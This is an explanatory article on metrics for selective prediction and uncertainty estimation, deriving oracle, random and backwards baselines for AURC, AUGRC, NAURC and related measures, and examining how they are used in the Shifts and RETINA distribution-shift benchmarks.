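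This may suit someone choosing a system to install, because the more accurate model leaves fewer errors on average over all coverages. But below about 74% coverage the other model leaves fewer, and at 70% it leaves none, while the 95% accurate model has a joint risk of 3.5%. The comparison also doesn't show whether an uncertainty score works.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. Yet no threshold could guarantee EfficientNet-V2-XL more than 95% accuracy on the photographs it retained, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

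### Random, oracle and backwards rankings

Ranking quality is usually separated from base accuracy by comparing a ranking's score with the scores of the best possible ranking and an uninformative ranking of the same predictions. Let $r$ be the base error.

A random ranking is equally likely to refer correct and incorrect predictions. On average, selective risk then stays at the base error rate $r$ at every coverage, so AURC is $r$. Joint risk is $r$ times coverage, so it falls linearly to zero as coverage does, and the area under it is $r/2$.

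The oracle ranking uses the true labels to refer every error before any correct prediction. No errors remain until coverage reaches $1-r$. Above that, the retained errors make up $\phi-(1-r)$ of all cases, where $\phi$ is coverage, so

$$\text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}} = \int_{1-r}^{1}\frac{\phi-(1-r)}{\phi}\,d\phi = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

The joint risk of the oracle is a triangle with base $r$ and height $r$, which has area $r^2/2$.

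Random is not the worst case. A score can rank backwards, so that the system refers every correct prediction before any error.

| Ranking | AURC | at $r = 0.3$ | AUGRC | at $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $r+(1-r)\ln(1-r)$ | 0.050 | $r^2/2$ | 0.045 |
| Random | $r$ | 0.300 | $r/2$ | 0.150 |
| Backwards | $r - r\ln r$ | 0.661 | $r - r^2/2$ | 0.255 |

A random ranking's AUGRC is exactly halfway between the oracle's and a backwards ranking's, but at this error rate its AURC is closer to the oracle's.

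A confidence score probably rarely ranks a whole test set backwards, but it can do so over part of the range. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) plot the curve for EfficientNet-V2-XL with its usual confidence score, the highest class probability. At low coverage, the model's selective risk rises as the system refers more photographs, although the score still does much better than random over the whole curve.

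The closed forms assume a large test set. In Geifman and colleagues' test on 10,000 photographs, the exact sum for the oracle was 0.04802 and the formula gave 0.04800. For the ten scans, the exact sum is 0.065 and the formula gives 0.050, so it is safer to compute the oracle from the same cases and in the same way as the curve.

### Correcting for base accuracy

For the ten scans, the excess AURC (E-AURC) is 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088. Geifman and colleagues hoped that subtracting the oracle's AURC would allow comparisons across problems, because a perfect ranking then always scores zero.

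E-AURC is zero for an oracle ranking at any accuracy, but its value for a random ranking, $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$, still depends on the base error rate $r$. That value is 0.049 for a 95% accurate model and 0.250 for a 70% accurate one, and it keeps growing until the base error reaches 63%. To match the E-AURC of a 95% accurate model that ranks at random, a 70% accurate model has to close about 80% of the gap between random and oracle ranking.

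Subtracting the oracle's area from AUGRC doesn't isolate ranking, although Traub and colleagues say it does and attribute this problem to AURC. In their own formula, subtracting the oracle's $r^2/2$ leaves $(1-A)\,r(1-r)$, which still depends on the base error $r$. With a failure AUROC of 0.8, the excess is 0.0095 at 95% accuracy and 0.042 at 70%. Removing the dependence on $r$ requires dividing the excess by $r(1-r)$.

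Cattelan and Silva do the equivalent for AURC. They point out that an AURC of 0.05 could come from a perfect score on one classifier and a random score on another. (The 70% and 95% accurate models above are such a pair, at 0.0503 and 0.05.) Their normalized AURC divides the excess by the excess of a random ranking:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}{r - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}$$

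NAURC is now always 0 for the oracle and 1 for a random ranking. For the ten scans, it is 0.088/0.235 = 0.376, so the ranking is about 62% of the way from random to oracle. A backwards ranking still has no fixed value, scoring 2.4 at 70% accuracy and 4.1 at 95%.

*When should we trust the annotation?* uses the same formula under the name "relative AURC", and its results show why raw areas mislead when a task is very hard. The task is to pick the right molecule from a list of candidates, given a mass spectrum. An ensemble ranked the right molecule first for only 13% of spectra. The best uncertainty score had a relative AURC of 0.347, which implies a raw AURC of about 0.69. Even the oracle's AURC is about 0.60, because the ensemble is wrong so often. When a prediction counted as right if the right molecule was anywhere in the top 20, the ensemble succeeded for 48% of spectra, and the best score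 had a relative AURC of 0.322 and a raw AURC of about 0.28. The raw areas differ by more than a factor of two, although the two scores do about equally well on the scale from oracle to random.

The prediction rejection ratio, an older measure that Malinin and co-workers proposed in 2017, normalizes the joint risk curve instead. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) defines it as the area between the random line and the score's curve, divided by the area between the random line and the oracle's curve. The ratio is 1 for the oracle and 0 for a random ranking. A negative ratio means that the score assigns higher uncertainty to right answers than to wrong ones.

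When each prediction is simply right or wrong, this ratio turns out to be the failure AUROC on a different scale. The distance from random to oracle is $r/2 - r^2/2 = r(1-r)/2$, so

$$\frac{\text{AUGRC}-\text{AUGRC}_{\text{oracle}}}{\text{AUGRC}_{\text{random}}-\text{AUGRC}_{\text{oracle}}} = \frac{(1-A)\,r(1-r)}{r(1-r)/2} = 2(1-A)$$

The prediction rejection ratio is one minus this, or $2A - 1$. Base error has cancelled. Galil and colleagues note that $2A-1$ is also Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which psychologists have used for decades to measure how well people's confidence tracks whether they are right. (With tied scores the match is no longer exact, because gamma leaves out tied pairs.)

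The ten scans have three errors and seven correct predictions, which makes 21 pairs of one error and one correct prediction. The error at position 4 is more uncertain than three of the correct predictions, the one at position 8 is more uncertain than six, and the one at position 10 is more uncertain than all seven. The error is therefore the more uncertain of the two in 16 pairs, which gives a failure AUROC of 16/21, or 0.762, and a prediction rejection ratio of 0.524.

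| Measure | Ten scans | Oracle | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.153 | 0.065 | 0.300 |
| E-AURC | 0.088 | 0 | 0.235 |
| NAURC | 0.376 | 0 | 1 |
| AUGRC | 0.110 | 0.060 | 0.165 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.762 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Prediction rejection ratio (joint risk) | 0.524 | 1 | 0 |

The ratio is still useful where the failure AUROC doesn't directly apply, as in translation, where an output can be partly right. The oracle then refers the largest errors first. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) use the ratio to test whether a score finds sentences that are hard to translate or transcribe.

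The name now covers several quantities. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) keeps the joint risk version and explains that the random line slopes down because an oracle answers the referred cases. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), which concerns programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, instead averages quality over the retained outputs only, as does *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). This makes the random line flat, and for right-or-wrong errors the ratio equals one minus NAURC. *ReDAct* (2026), on when language-model agents should defer a decision, also uses retained quality but stops at 50% referral so that heavy referral can't inflate the result.

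On the ten scans, the joint risk version gives 0.52 and the retained-quality version gives 0.62. Averaging retained quality over only the six coverages from 50% to 100% gives 0.45. All three numbers come from the same predictions in the same order, but someone who found them in three papers would probably conclude that one score was clearly better than another.

Galil and colleagues prefer the failure AUROC for comparing networks of different accuracy. Cattelan and Silva object that tuning a score to maximize the failure AUROC may worsen its AURC. This is a good reason to prefer NAURC only if AURC is the right goal, which depends on how much weight confident errors deserve.

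### Correcting an error can make the ranking look worse

Dividing by the right baseline removes accuracy from the formula, but accuracy still affects which errors are left to find. Suppose better training corrects one of the three errors in the ten-scan example without changing the order of the scans.

| Errors at positions | Accuracy | AURC | AUGRC | E-AURC | NAURC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
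| 4, 8, 10 | 70% | 0.153 | 0.110 | 0.088 | 0.376 | 0.762 |
| 4, 8 | 80% | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.664 | 0.563 |
| 8, 10 | 80% | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 0.938 |

In the second row, the model now gets scan 10 right, which was its least confident prediction and the easiest error to catch. AURC and AUGRC both improve, but all three corrected measures get worse. The ranking is in fact worse, since the first scan that goes to the doctor is now one the model classified correctly. But a reader who saw only a failure AUROC of 0.563 next to the old 0.762 might think the new training had damaged the uncertainty score. In the third row, the model instead corrects scan 4, its most confident error, and the three corrected measures improve sharply.

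A method can also raise its failure AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors are easy to detect. In the table, for example, the first row has accuracy ten points lower than the second but a higher failure AUROC (0.762 against 0.563). Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, warn that some uncertainty scores change the classifier, for instance because they require dropout or a different training loss. Each such score "creates their individual test set" of errors. Reporting accuracy alongside failure AUROC would reveal the loss, but then someone has to decide how to weigh the two. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because it settles this trade-off in a single number.

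In practice, whether more accurate models make errors that are harder to detect seems to depend on the model. Galil and colleagues found strong correlations between accuracy and failure AUROC within families of networks that share a design, but the sign varied. As networks got larger and more accurate, failure AUROC improved in the DLA family and deteriorated in the XCiT family. Cattelan and Silva tuned the confidence scores of 84 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones still tended to have better NAURCs.

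Probably only a small part of that last correlation, if any, is an artifact of how NAURC is normalized. The normalization fixes only the values for oracle and random rankings, so scores in between can vary with accuracy even when the failure AUROC doesn't. If a model's errors are always spread evenly among the less confident half of its correct predictions, its failure AUROC is 0.75 at any accuracy, while its NAURC is 0.309 at 95% accuracy and 0.321 at 70%. So the more accurate classifiers in Cattelan and Silva's study most likely did rank their own errors better.

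### Comparing scores on one predictor

The cleanest way to separate ranking quality from base accuracy is to keep the predictor fixed and change only the uncertainty score. The errors and the oracle and random baselines are then the same for every score. AURC, E-AURC and NAURC rank the scores identically, and AUGRC, the failure AUROC and the joint risk version of the prediction rejection ratio also agree with one another. The only remaining disagreement is between these two groups, because they weight confident errors differently.

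Cattelan and Silva computed many confidence scores for each of 84 trained classifiers, using the network's existing outputs without retraining. They tuned the scores on 5,000 photographs and tested them on 45,000, and repeated this with ten random splits.

A network's NAURC can depend heavily on how its confidence score is computed. With the highest class probability as the score, EfficientNet-V2-XL had a NAURC of 0.440, much worse than the 0.184 of VGG16, an older and less accurate network. Another score, computed from the same outputs, lowered EfficientNet-V2-XL's NAURC to 0.169, while no score noticeably improved VGG16's, so EfficientNet-V2-XL is slightly ahead when each network uses its best score. Its high NAURC was therefore due to the original score rather than to errors that are hard to detect. With that score it could not reach a 2% error rate at any coverage, but with the better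 one it reached 2% while retaining 55% of the photographs. Cattelan and Silva found considerable gains of this kind for 58 of the 84 classifiers.

Scores that need their own training can't be swapped this way. Jaeger and colleagues hold the network's architecture and training procedure constant as far as possible, so that any remaining change in accuracy comes from the score. Because DeepGamblers uses a special loss that might improve the classifier itself, they test the retrained network both with its abstention score and with scores based on ordinary class probabilities.

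Cattelan and Silva cite a similar experiment by Feng and co-workers, who took several networks trained specifically for selective classification and discarded the output meant to decide which cases to refer. Using the highest class probability instead gave better results. Any gains from those training methods had therefore come from the predictor, and a comparison of complete systems would have wrongly attributed them to the referral output.

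### What is the best ranking a real score could reach?

Every normalized measure so far treats the oracle's ranking as a perfect score, but the oracle uses the actual outcome of each case. An uncertainty score is computed from the input alone, so at best it can give the *chance* that the prediction is right.

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on every case. No case is a better candidate for referral than any other, so no score can beat a random ranking except by luck. The oracle's AURC is 0.005, but the best achievable AURC is 0.100. Even the best possible score would therefore get a NAURC of 1 and a failure AUROC of 0.5, the same as a random ranking.

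Geifman and colleagues use two definitions of a perfect ordering in one paper. They define an optimal confidence score as one that orders cases by their probability of error. But to compute E-AURC, they take a score's AURC and subtract the AURC of an ordering made "in hindsight", using the errors that actually happened.

The gap between a real curve and the oracle's therefore has two parts. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that the model's prediction on input $x$ is right. At coverage $c$, let $S_c$ be the cases that the real score retains, and let $S_c^{*}$ be the cases with the highest $p(x)$. Adding and subtracting the same quantity gives

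$$\underbrace{\text{acc}_{\text{oracle}}(c) - \text{acc}(c)}_{\text{gap}} = \underbrace{\text{acc}_{\text{oracle}}(c) - \mathbb{E}[p \mid S_c^{*}]}_{\text{unattainable}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p \mid S_c^{*}] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid S_c]}_{\text{ranking}}$$

where $\text{acc}(c)$ is the accuracy on retained cases in a very large test set. Neither part can be negative. The first is out of reach for any score that sees only the input, and the second is what a better score could recover. Averaged over all coverages, the left side is E-AURC, so E-AURC splits in the same way.

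Suppose half of all scans are clear and the model always gets them right, while the other half are ambiguous and it gets 80% of them right. The base error is then 10%. The best possible score ranks the clear scans first for retention, followed by the ambiguous ones in any order.

| Ranking | AURC | NAURC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the outcomes | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
| Best possible score | 0.031 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
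| Random | 0.100 | 1 | 0.5 |

A random score has an E-AURC of 0.095. No score could remove 0.026 of this, and the other 0.069 is due to ranking. A score with a failure AUROC of 0.75 would look mediocre on the usual scale, but hardly any other score could do better.

If the labels have no noise, $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1 for every input, and the unattainable part disappears. Even then, the oracle may be a strange target. With two classes, finding a score that identifies every error would be as hard as finding a perfect classifier, because flipping the flagged predictions would correct every error.

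A measured curve therefore gives only the sum of the two parts. A NAURC of 0.4 could mean that a much better score is possible, or that the scans are so ambiguous that no score would do much better. Separating the two parts requires an outside estimate of $p(x)$, for instance from several experts who label the same scans.

### What widens the gap?

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, try to trace the gap to its causes. They give an upper bound on the measured gap at each coverage:

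$$\text{measured gap} \le \text{Bayes} + \text{approximation} + \text{ranking} + \text{statistical} + \text{practical}$$

The Bayes term is the error that even the best possible classifier would make on the retained cases because the labels are noisy. The approximation term is meant to capture how much worse the actual classifier is than that ideal one. The ranking term is the same as the ranking part of the exact split. The statistical term accounts for random variation from using a finite test set and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The last term covers practical problems, mainly imperfect training and distribution shift, and smaller ones such as tied scores.

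Rabanser and Papernot's "error budget" is an upper bound on the gap. Unlike the items in a budget, its terms can add up to far more than the gap itself, so a large term needn't account for a large share of it.

There is also a mistake in the approximation term. For two classes, labelled 0 and 1, it compares the chance that the classifier is right with the chance that the label is 1. Suppose a classifier always answers 1, on data where the label is 1 only 10% of the time. Both chances are 10%, so the approximation term is zero. The ranking term is also zero, because every case is equally likely to be an error. The Bayes term is 10%, so the bound on the gap between the oracle and the classifier is 10 points. But at 10% coverage the oracle is 100% accurate and the classifier is 10% accurate, which is a gap of 90 points.

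The natural repair is to compare the classifier's chance of being right with the ideal classifier's chance. The Bayes and approximation terms then add up to the selective risk. The gap can never be larger than the selective risk, because the oracle can't be more than 100% accurate, so the bound holds even without the ranking term. It therefore can't be used to measure how much of a gap comes from poor ranking, and the exact two-part split is more useful for that.

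In experiments that don't depend on the bound, Rabanser and Papernot varied one condition at a time and measured E-AURC. They started with an artificial problem in which two classes form interlocking crescents.

- **Noise.** They blurred the crescents into each other in four steps, and the curve dropped with each step. For real photographs, they used data sets in which people had relabelled the images, and tested separately on the 10%, 25% and 50% of images with the noisiest labels. More label noise again meant a lower curve.
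- **Model capacity.** A straight-line classifier had a larger gap on the crescents than a small neural network. Among networks for photographs of objects and cars, a simple network had a larger gap than two deeper ones.
- **Shift.** They sheared, rotated and moved the crescents after training, corrupted photographs with noise, blur and artificial weather, and tested a cancer detector on tissue slides from a different hospital. The curve fell further below the oracle's as the shift grew.

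All three changes also make the model less accurate, which can raise E-AURC by itself. Even with a completely random score, E-AURC rises from 0.049 to 0.250 as accuracy falls from 95% to 70%. A weaker network would have a higher E-AURC than a stronger one if both ranked their errors equally well. The experiments show that noise, low capacity and shift push a system further from its oracle, but not that they make the uncertainty score worse at ranking errors.

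When Cattelan and Silva tested the effect of shift using a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, NAURC got worse for all their classifiers. Accuracy also fell, and the relation between NAURC and accuracy stayed much the same as on the original test set. They conclude that the drop in accuracy explains the worse NAURC. Shift may therefore do less separate damage to the ranking than the change in NAURC suggests.

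Rabanser and Papernot also test more directly whether the ranking could be improved. They train a small second network to predict, from the main network's internal features, whether the main network will be wrong. If the second network predicts errors better than the main network's own confidence does, the confidence score must be missing some information about errors. On CIFAR-10, with its ten easy classes, the second network's advantage barely changed during training. On CIFAR-100, the advantage grew considerably for a single network with ordinary class probabilities but stayed near zero for an ensemble of five. On photographs of car models, it grew even more for the single network.

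They conclude that a system is "effectively oracle-optimal" whenever the second network can't do better. That goes too far, since a larger network or one with other features might still find a pattern. A positive result can also mislead, because they measure the advantage in squared error, which falls when the second network puts the probabilities on a more accurate scale, even if the order of the cases stays the same. Scoring the second network's forecasts by failure AUROC, on the same predictions, would avoid that problem. Any improvement would then be a ranking gain that a real score had achieved, and so a lower limit on the part of the gap that is worth working on.

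## How do distribution-shift benchmarks use retention curves?

A change in the data can lower a model's accuracy, worsen its ranking of examples by uncertainty, or both. Researchers used to test for these separately, measuring robustness by how far accuracy fell on shifted data and uncertainty by how well a score could tell shifted examples from familiar ones. Malinin and colleagues built the Shifts benchmark to test both at once, using one error-retention curve over a pool of familiar and shifted data.

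These benchmarks pool shifted and unshifted examples because the label "shifted" is a poor guide to where a model fails. A model may forecast some unfamiliar weather accurately, so its uncertainty there should be low. It may also fail on rare examples from the same source as its training data, where its uncertainty should be high. A test of shift detection would penalize the right behaviour in both cases. The benchmarks also assume that shift labels are unavailable at test time, so a single referral order must cover the whole pool. The area under the retention curve, R-AUC, improves with both smaller errors and better ranking.

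### The five tasks

Shifts began with three tasks. Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Shifts 2.0*, added two more, in medicine and shipping.

| Task | What the model predicts | Familiar data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Air temperature, or one of nine classes of cloud and precipitation | Tropical, dry and mild climates, September to early April | Snow and polar climates, mid-May to early July |
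| Translation | Russian version of an English sentence | Parliamentary and news text for training, news text for testing | Reddit posts with slang, profanity and poor grammar |
| Vehicle motion | Paths of nearby vehicles over the next five seconds | Moscow, without rain or snow | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including rain and snow |
| Brain lesions | Which points in a 3D scan belong to multiple sclerosis lesions | Scans from four cities in France and the Netherlands | Scans from Lausanne |
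| Ship power | Engine power of a cargo ship | One range of wind speeds and dates | Other wind speeds and later dates |

Shifted records make up about half of the weather evaluation pool (576,626 of 1,137,731), but the published average errors imply that only about a fifth of the vehicle motion scenes are shifted.

### Tracing a curve when errors have sizes

Most of these tasks are scored by the size of the error instead of by whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model makes five temperature forecasts. In order from most to least uncertain, they miss by 3, 1, 4, 2 and 0 degrees, so the squared errors are 9, 1, 16, 4 and 0. With all five retained, the mean squared error is 30/5 = 6. Replacing the most uncertain forecast with the true temperature removes 9 from the total, and the mean falls to 21/5 = 4.2. The next replacement removes 1, and the one after that removes 16.

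| Forecasts retained | Model's ranking | Random ranking, on average | Optimal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area, joining the points with straight lines | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The optimal ranking replaces the largest errors first. Its area is 1.6 below random, while the model's is 0.6 below, which gives a prediction rejection ratio of 0.375. Most of the shortfall comes from the 4-degree miss, which accounts for more than half of the total squared error but was ranked third for replacement. Moving it to first would lower the model's area from 2.4 to 1.52. An R-AUC for squared error can therefore depend heavily on where the uncertainty score ranks a few very bad forecasts.

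A random ranking has an area of half the base error, just as it does when predictions are scored only as right or wrong, so readers can easily compare a published R-AUC with random referral.

### What the weather and driving results show

Malinin and colleagues built their ten temperature models with CatBoost, a library that builds large collections of decision trees. A single model had an R-AUC of 2.320 on the evaluation pool, and the ensemble of ten had 1.335. Their appendix also covers the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. In the table below, the base error is the square of each published root mean squared error, and the random area is half the base error.

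| Forecaster | Base error | Random area | R-AUC | Reduction from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, single | 4.67 | 2.33 | 2.320 | about 1% |
| CatBoost, ensemble | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.335 | 33% |
| FT-Transformer, single | 4.20 | 2.10 | 1.386 | 34% |
| FT-Transformer, ensemble | 3.69 | 1.84 | 1.168 | 37% |

The single CatBoost model's uncertainty was almost useless for referral on this pool. The ensemble's better accuracy would have lowered the area from 2.33 to 2.00 even with random referral, so accuracy explains about a third of its gain. The other two thirds came from removing the large errors earlier.

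Good referral does not necessarily require an ensemble. A single FT-Transformer did almost as well as an ensemble of ten CatBoost models, and ensembling FT-Transformers improved the result much less than ensembling CatBoost models did. Much of the CatBoost ensemble's advantage probably came from the poor uncertainty estimates of a single CatBoost model.

In the cloud and precipitation task, predictions are either right or wrong, so the formula linking AUGRC to failure AUROC applies. Ensembling raised accuracy from 55.5% to 57.3% and lowered R-AUC from 0.180 to 0.164. By that formula, failure AUROC rose from about 0.67 to 0.70, so ranking and accuracy both improved slightly.

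The driving results show that the more accurate model can have the worse area under its retention curve. Malinin and colleagues compared behavioural cloning networks, which learn to imitate recorded paths directly, with the Deep Imitative Model (DIM), which learns a more flexible probability distribution over paths. The error measure, corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL), is large when a model gave little probability to the path the vehicle took.

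| Ensemble of five | Base cNLL | Random area | R-AUC | Reduction from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 65.20 | 32.6 | 10.57 | 68% |
| DIM | 56.73 | 28.4 | 15.16 | 47% |

DIM has the lower error before any referral, but behavioural cloning has the smaller area under its retention curve, so the two curves must cross. A company whose remote operators could take over only a tiny share of scenes might still do better with DIM. Malinin and colleagues infer that behavioural cloning has the more informative uncertainty. That is likely, but its errors may also be concentrated in fewer, worse scenes, in which case a ranking of the same quality would remove them faster. Comparing each model with its own optimal curve would help separate the two explanations.

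The results also depend on the error measure. When error was measured as average distance from the true path, weighted by the model's confidence in each predicted path, behavioural cloning had both a lower error before any referral (1.082 against 1.490) and a better R-AUC (0.258 against 0.411), so there is no trade-off between accuracy and referral on this measure.

### The results from Shifts 2.0

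Model rankings by error and by R-AUC also differ on the ship-power task. Besides real measurements, Malinin and colleagues used 2.5 million artificial records generated by a physics model. These records evenly cover combinations of speed, weather and other conditions, including ones a real crew would avoid. On this set, an ensemble of symbolic models from DeepSea, a company that optimizes cargo ships' routes to save fuel, had a root mean squared error of 1,204 kW, compared with 1,427 kW for an ensemble of neural networks. But the neural networks had a slightly better R-AUC, at 4.20 against 4.41 (in units of 100,000 kW²), because their uncertainty estimates were better at flagging errors. On the real data, the neural networks had both the lower error and the better R-AUC, at 9.52 against 13.56.

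For brain lesions, the base measure scores how well the model's marked region overlaps the experts', adjusted for how much lesion a patient has. The uncertainty score ranks individual points in the scan. On shifted development scans from Ljubljana, a network trained with dropout had an overlap of 48.35% and an R-AUC of 8.76. Running it five times with dropout left on reduced the overlap to 44.70% but improved the R-AUC to 6.77. Malinin and colleagues take this as evidence for the value of measuring epistemic uncertainty. But they also changed the uncertainty score, from the entropy of a single output to a measure of disagreement between the runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running the network several times. An ordinary ensemble trained without dropout did better than either, with 50.85% overlap and an R-AUC of 4.66.

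### F1-retention curves

Malinin and colleagues worried that the area under an error-retention curve can mostly reflect base performance when most errors are about the same size, because there are then few especially bad predictions to remove, even with an optimal ranking. They add that in regression, measurement noise dominates the curve at low retention, after referral has removed most of the systematic errors.

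Their translation results support the first concern. If error is 100 minus the translation quality score, the single models have a random area of 36.62 and an R-AUC of 34.80, and the ensemble has 36.40 and 34.57. Both R-AUCs are only about 5% better than random. The ensemble's R-AUC improvement of 0.23 is almost exactly what its better translations would produce with no change in ranking.

Their alternative, the F1-retention curve, first reduces each error to a yes-or-no judgement:

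1. Choose the largest acceptable error. For temperature it is one degree, since most people can't feel a smaller difference.
2. At each retention level, treat the retained predictions as the ones the system believes to be acceptable.
3. Compute *precision*, the share of retained predictions that really are acceptable.
4. Compute *recall*, the share of all acceptable predictions that the system retained.
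5. Combine them into $F1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and plot this against the retention level.

Two of the five example forecasts are acceptable, the ones that miss by 0 and 1 degrees. After the system refers the 3-degree miss, it retains four forecasts, with a precision of 2/4, a recall of 2/2 and an F1 of 0.67. When it next refers the 1-degree miss, precision drops to 1/3, recall to 1/2 and F1 to 0.40. The error-retention curve only fell from 4.2 to 4.0 at this step, so F1 penalizes a wasted referral much more. However, F1 counts the 2-degree and 4-degree misses as equally bad.

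The area under this curve, F1-AUC, is meant to be high for a good system. Traub and colleagues showed that it can fall as a model gets more accurate. To see why, let acc be the share of acceptable predictions and suppose the ranking is perfect. At any retention $c$ up to acc, every retained prediction is acceptable, so precision is 1 and recall is $c/\text{acc}$. Above that point, recall is 1 and precision is $\text{acc}/c$. Putting these into the formula for F1 and integrating gives

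$$\text{F1-AUC} = \int_0^{\text{acc}}\frac{2c}{\text{acc}+c}\,dc + \int_{\text{acc}}^{1}\frac{2\,\text{acc}}{\text{acc}+c}\,dc = 2\,\text{acc}\left[1+\ln\frac{1+1/\text{acc}}{4}\right]$$

For a random ranking, precision is acc and recall is $c$ at every retention, and the area is $2\,\text{acc}\,[1-\text{acc}\ln(1+1/\text{acc})]$.

| Acceptable predictions | F1-AUC, perfect ranking | F1-AUC, random ranking |
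|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.612 | 0.299 |
| 56% | 0.715 | 0.477 |
| 80% | 0.679 | 0.562 |
| 100% | 0.614 | 0.614 |

With perfect ranking, the area under the F1-retention curve peaks when about 56% of predictions are acceptable. A model whose predictions are all acceptable scores about the same as one with a quarter acceptable. When every prediction is acceptable, each referral lowers recall without raising precision, and the area includes these lower F1 scores because it averages over all retention levels.

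The table also shows that F1-AUC rises with accuracy throughout when the ranking is random, so only models that rank their errors well can score lower by becoming more accurate. The objection probably doesn't apply to the temperature task either, because the ensemble's published F1 at 95% retention implies that between 45% and 53% of its forecasts were acceptable.

The driving task is more susceptible to the flaw. The same calculation gives roughly 75% to 86% acceptable predictions for behavioural cloning. Moving from one network to five improved its R-AUC from 12.91 to 10.57 and its F1 at 95% retention from 88.4% to 89.7%, but F1-AUC only rose from 65.0% to 65.1%. F1 at 95% retention, which Malinin and colleagues also report, has a much milder version of the flaw. A model that is always right scores 0.974, while a 95% accurate model with a perfect ranking scores 1.

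### Pooled and separate curves

Pooling has a weakness of its own. A score can look good on the pool just by recognizing the shifted domain. Suppose half the scans come from a familiar hospital, where the model is wrong 10% of the time, and half from a new hospital, where it is wrong 50% of the time. A score that only identifies the hospital, and orders the scans at random within each one, gives these results:

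| Scans | Base error | R-AUC | R-AUC of a random ranking | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hospital | 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| New hospital | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 30% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.74 |

A service that receives the same mixture of scans would get this gain, because referring the new hospital's scans to a doctor first does remove more errors. But the score wouldn't help the new hospital decide which of its own scans to refer. Someone looking only at a pooled curve can't tell this score from one that finds errors within each hospital.

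The good driving result probably doesn't come from such a shortcut, because the behavioural-cloning ensemble's uncertainty barely separated the new cities from Moscow, with a detection AUROC of 52.1%, where 50% is chance. In the weather task, the scores that were best at detecting the shifted climates were not the best at finding errors.

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, drew separate curves for familiar and shifted data. Their benchmark, RETINA, uses photographs of the retina to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They trained networks on 35,126 photographs from the United States, then tested them on 42,670 more from the same collection and on 2,929 from India, taken with different equipment. The table gives accuracy on the retained photographs. The variational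 networks learn a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one.

| Model | Photographs | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | US | 88.6% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| Single network | India | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | US | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | India | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Three variational networks | US | 87.8% | 95.4% | 96.7% |
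| Three variational networks | India | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

On the Indian photographs, the dropout network's curve is almost flat, and the single network's curve rises slightly and then falls below its starting point. At 70% referral, the single network's retained errors amount to 4.4% of all the Indian photographs, compared with 4.1% under random referral. This is slightly worse than random uncertainty, which Band and colleagues describe as the worst possible case. Shift doesn't always ruin a ranking, since the variational networks' accuracy still rose by seven points.

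Band and colleagues put more emphasis on another curve, which plots the diagnostic AUC of the retained cases. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For the single network, the AUC fell from 92.2% with no referral to 55.4% at 70% referral, and they write that uncertainty-based referral "actively hurts model performance". This overstates the result, because referral changes which eyes the AUC compares, so the AUC can fall even when the share of wrong diagnoses also falls. For Monte Carlo dropout, the AUC fell from 94.0% to 65.3% while accuracy on the same retained photographs rose by 1.4 points.

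Separate curves also can't show how a model ranks familiar cases against shifted ones. Band and colleagues also pooled the two countries' photographs, repeating the Indian ones until both countries were equally represented. If a clinic referred the same share from each country, the area under the pooled accuracy curve would be the mean of the two separate areas. Referring by uncertainty across the whole pool should give a larger area than this, but in their results the area was smaller.

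| Ensemble of three | US area | India area | Mean of the two | Balanced pool | Shift detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.3% | 89.0% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 39.5% |
| Ordinary networks | 96.5% | 91.0% | 93.8% | 92.9% | 41.7% |
| Rank-1 networks | 96.2% | 92.8% | 94.5% | 94.1% | 48.9% |
| Variational networks | 94.8% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 52.4% |

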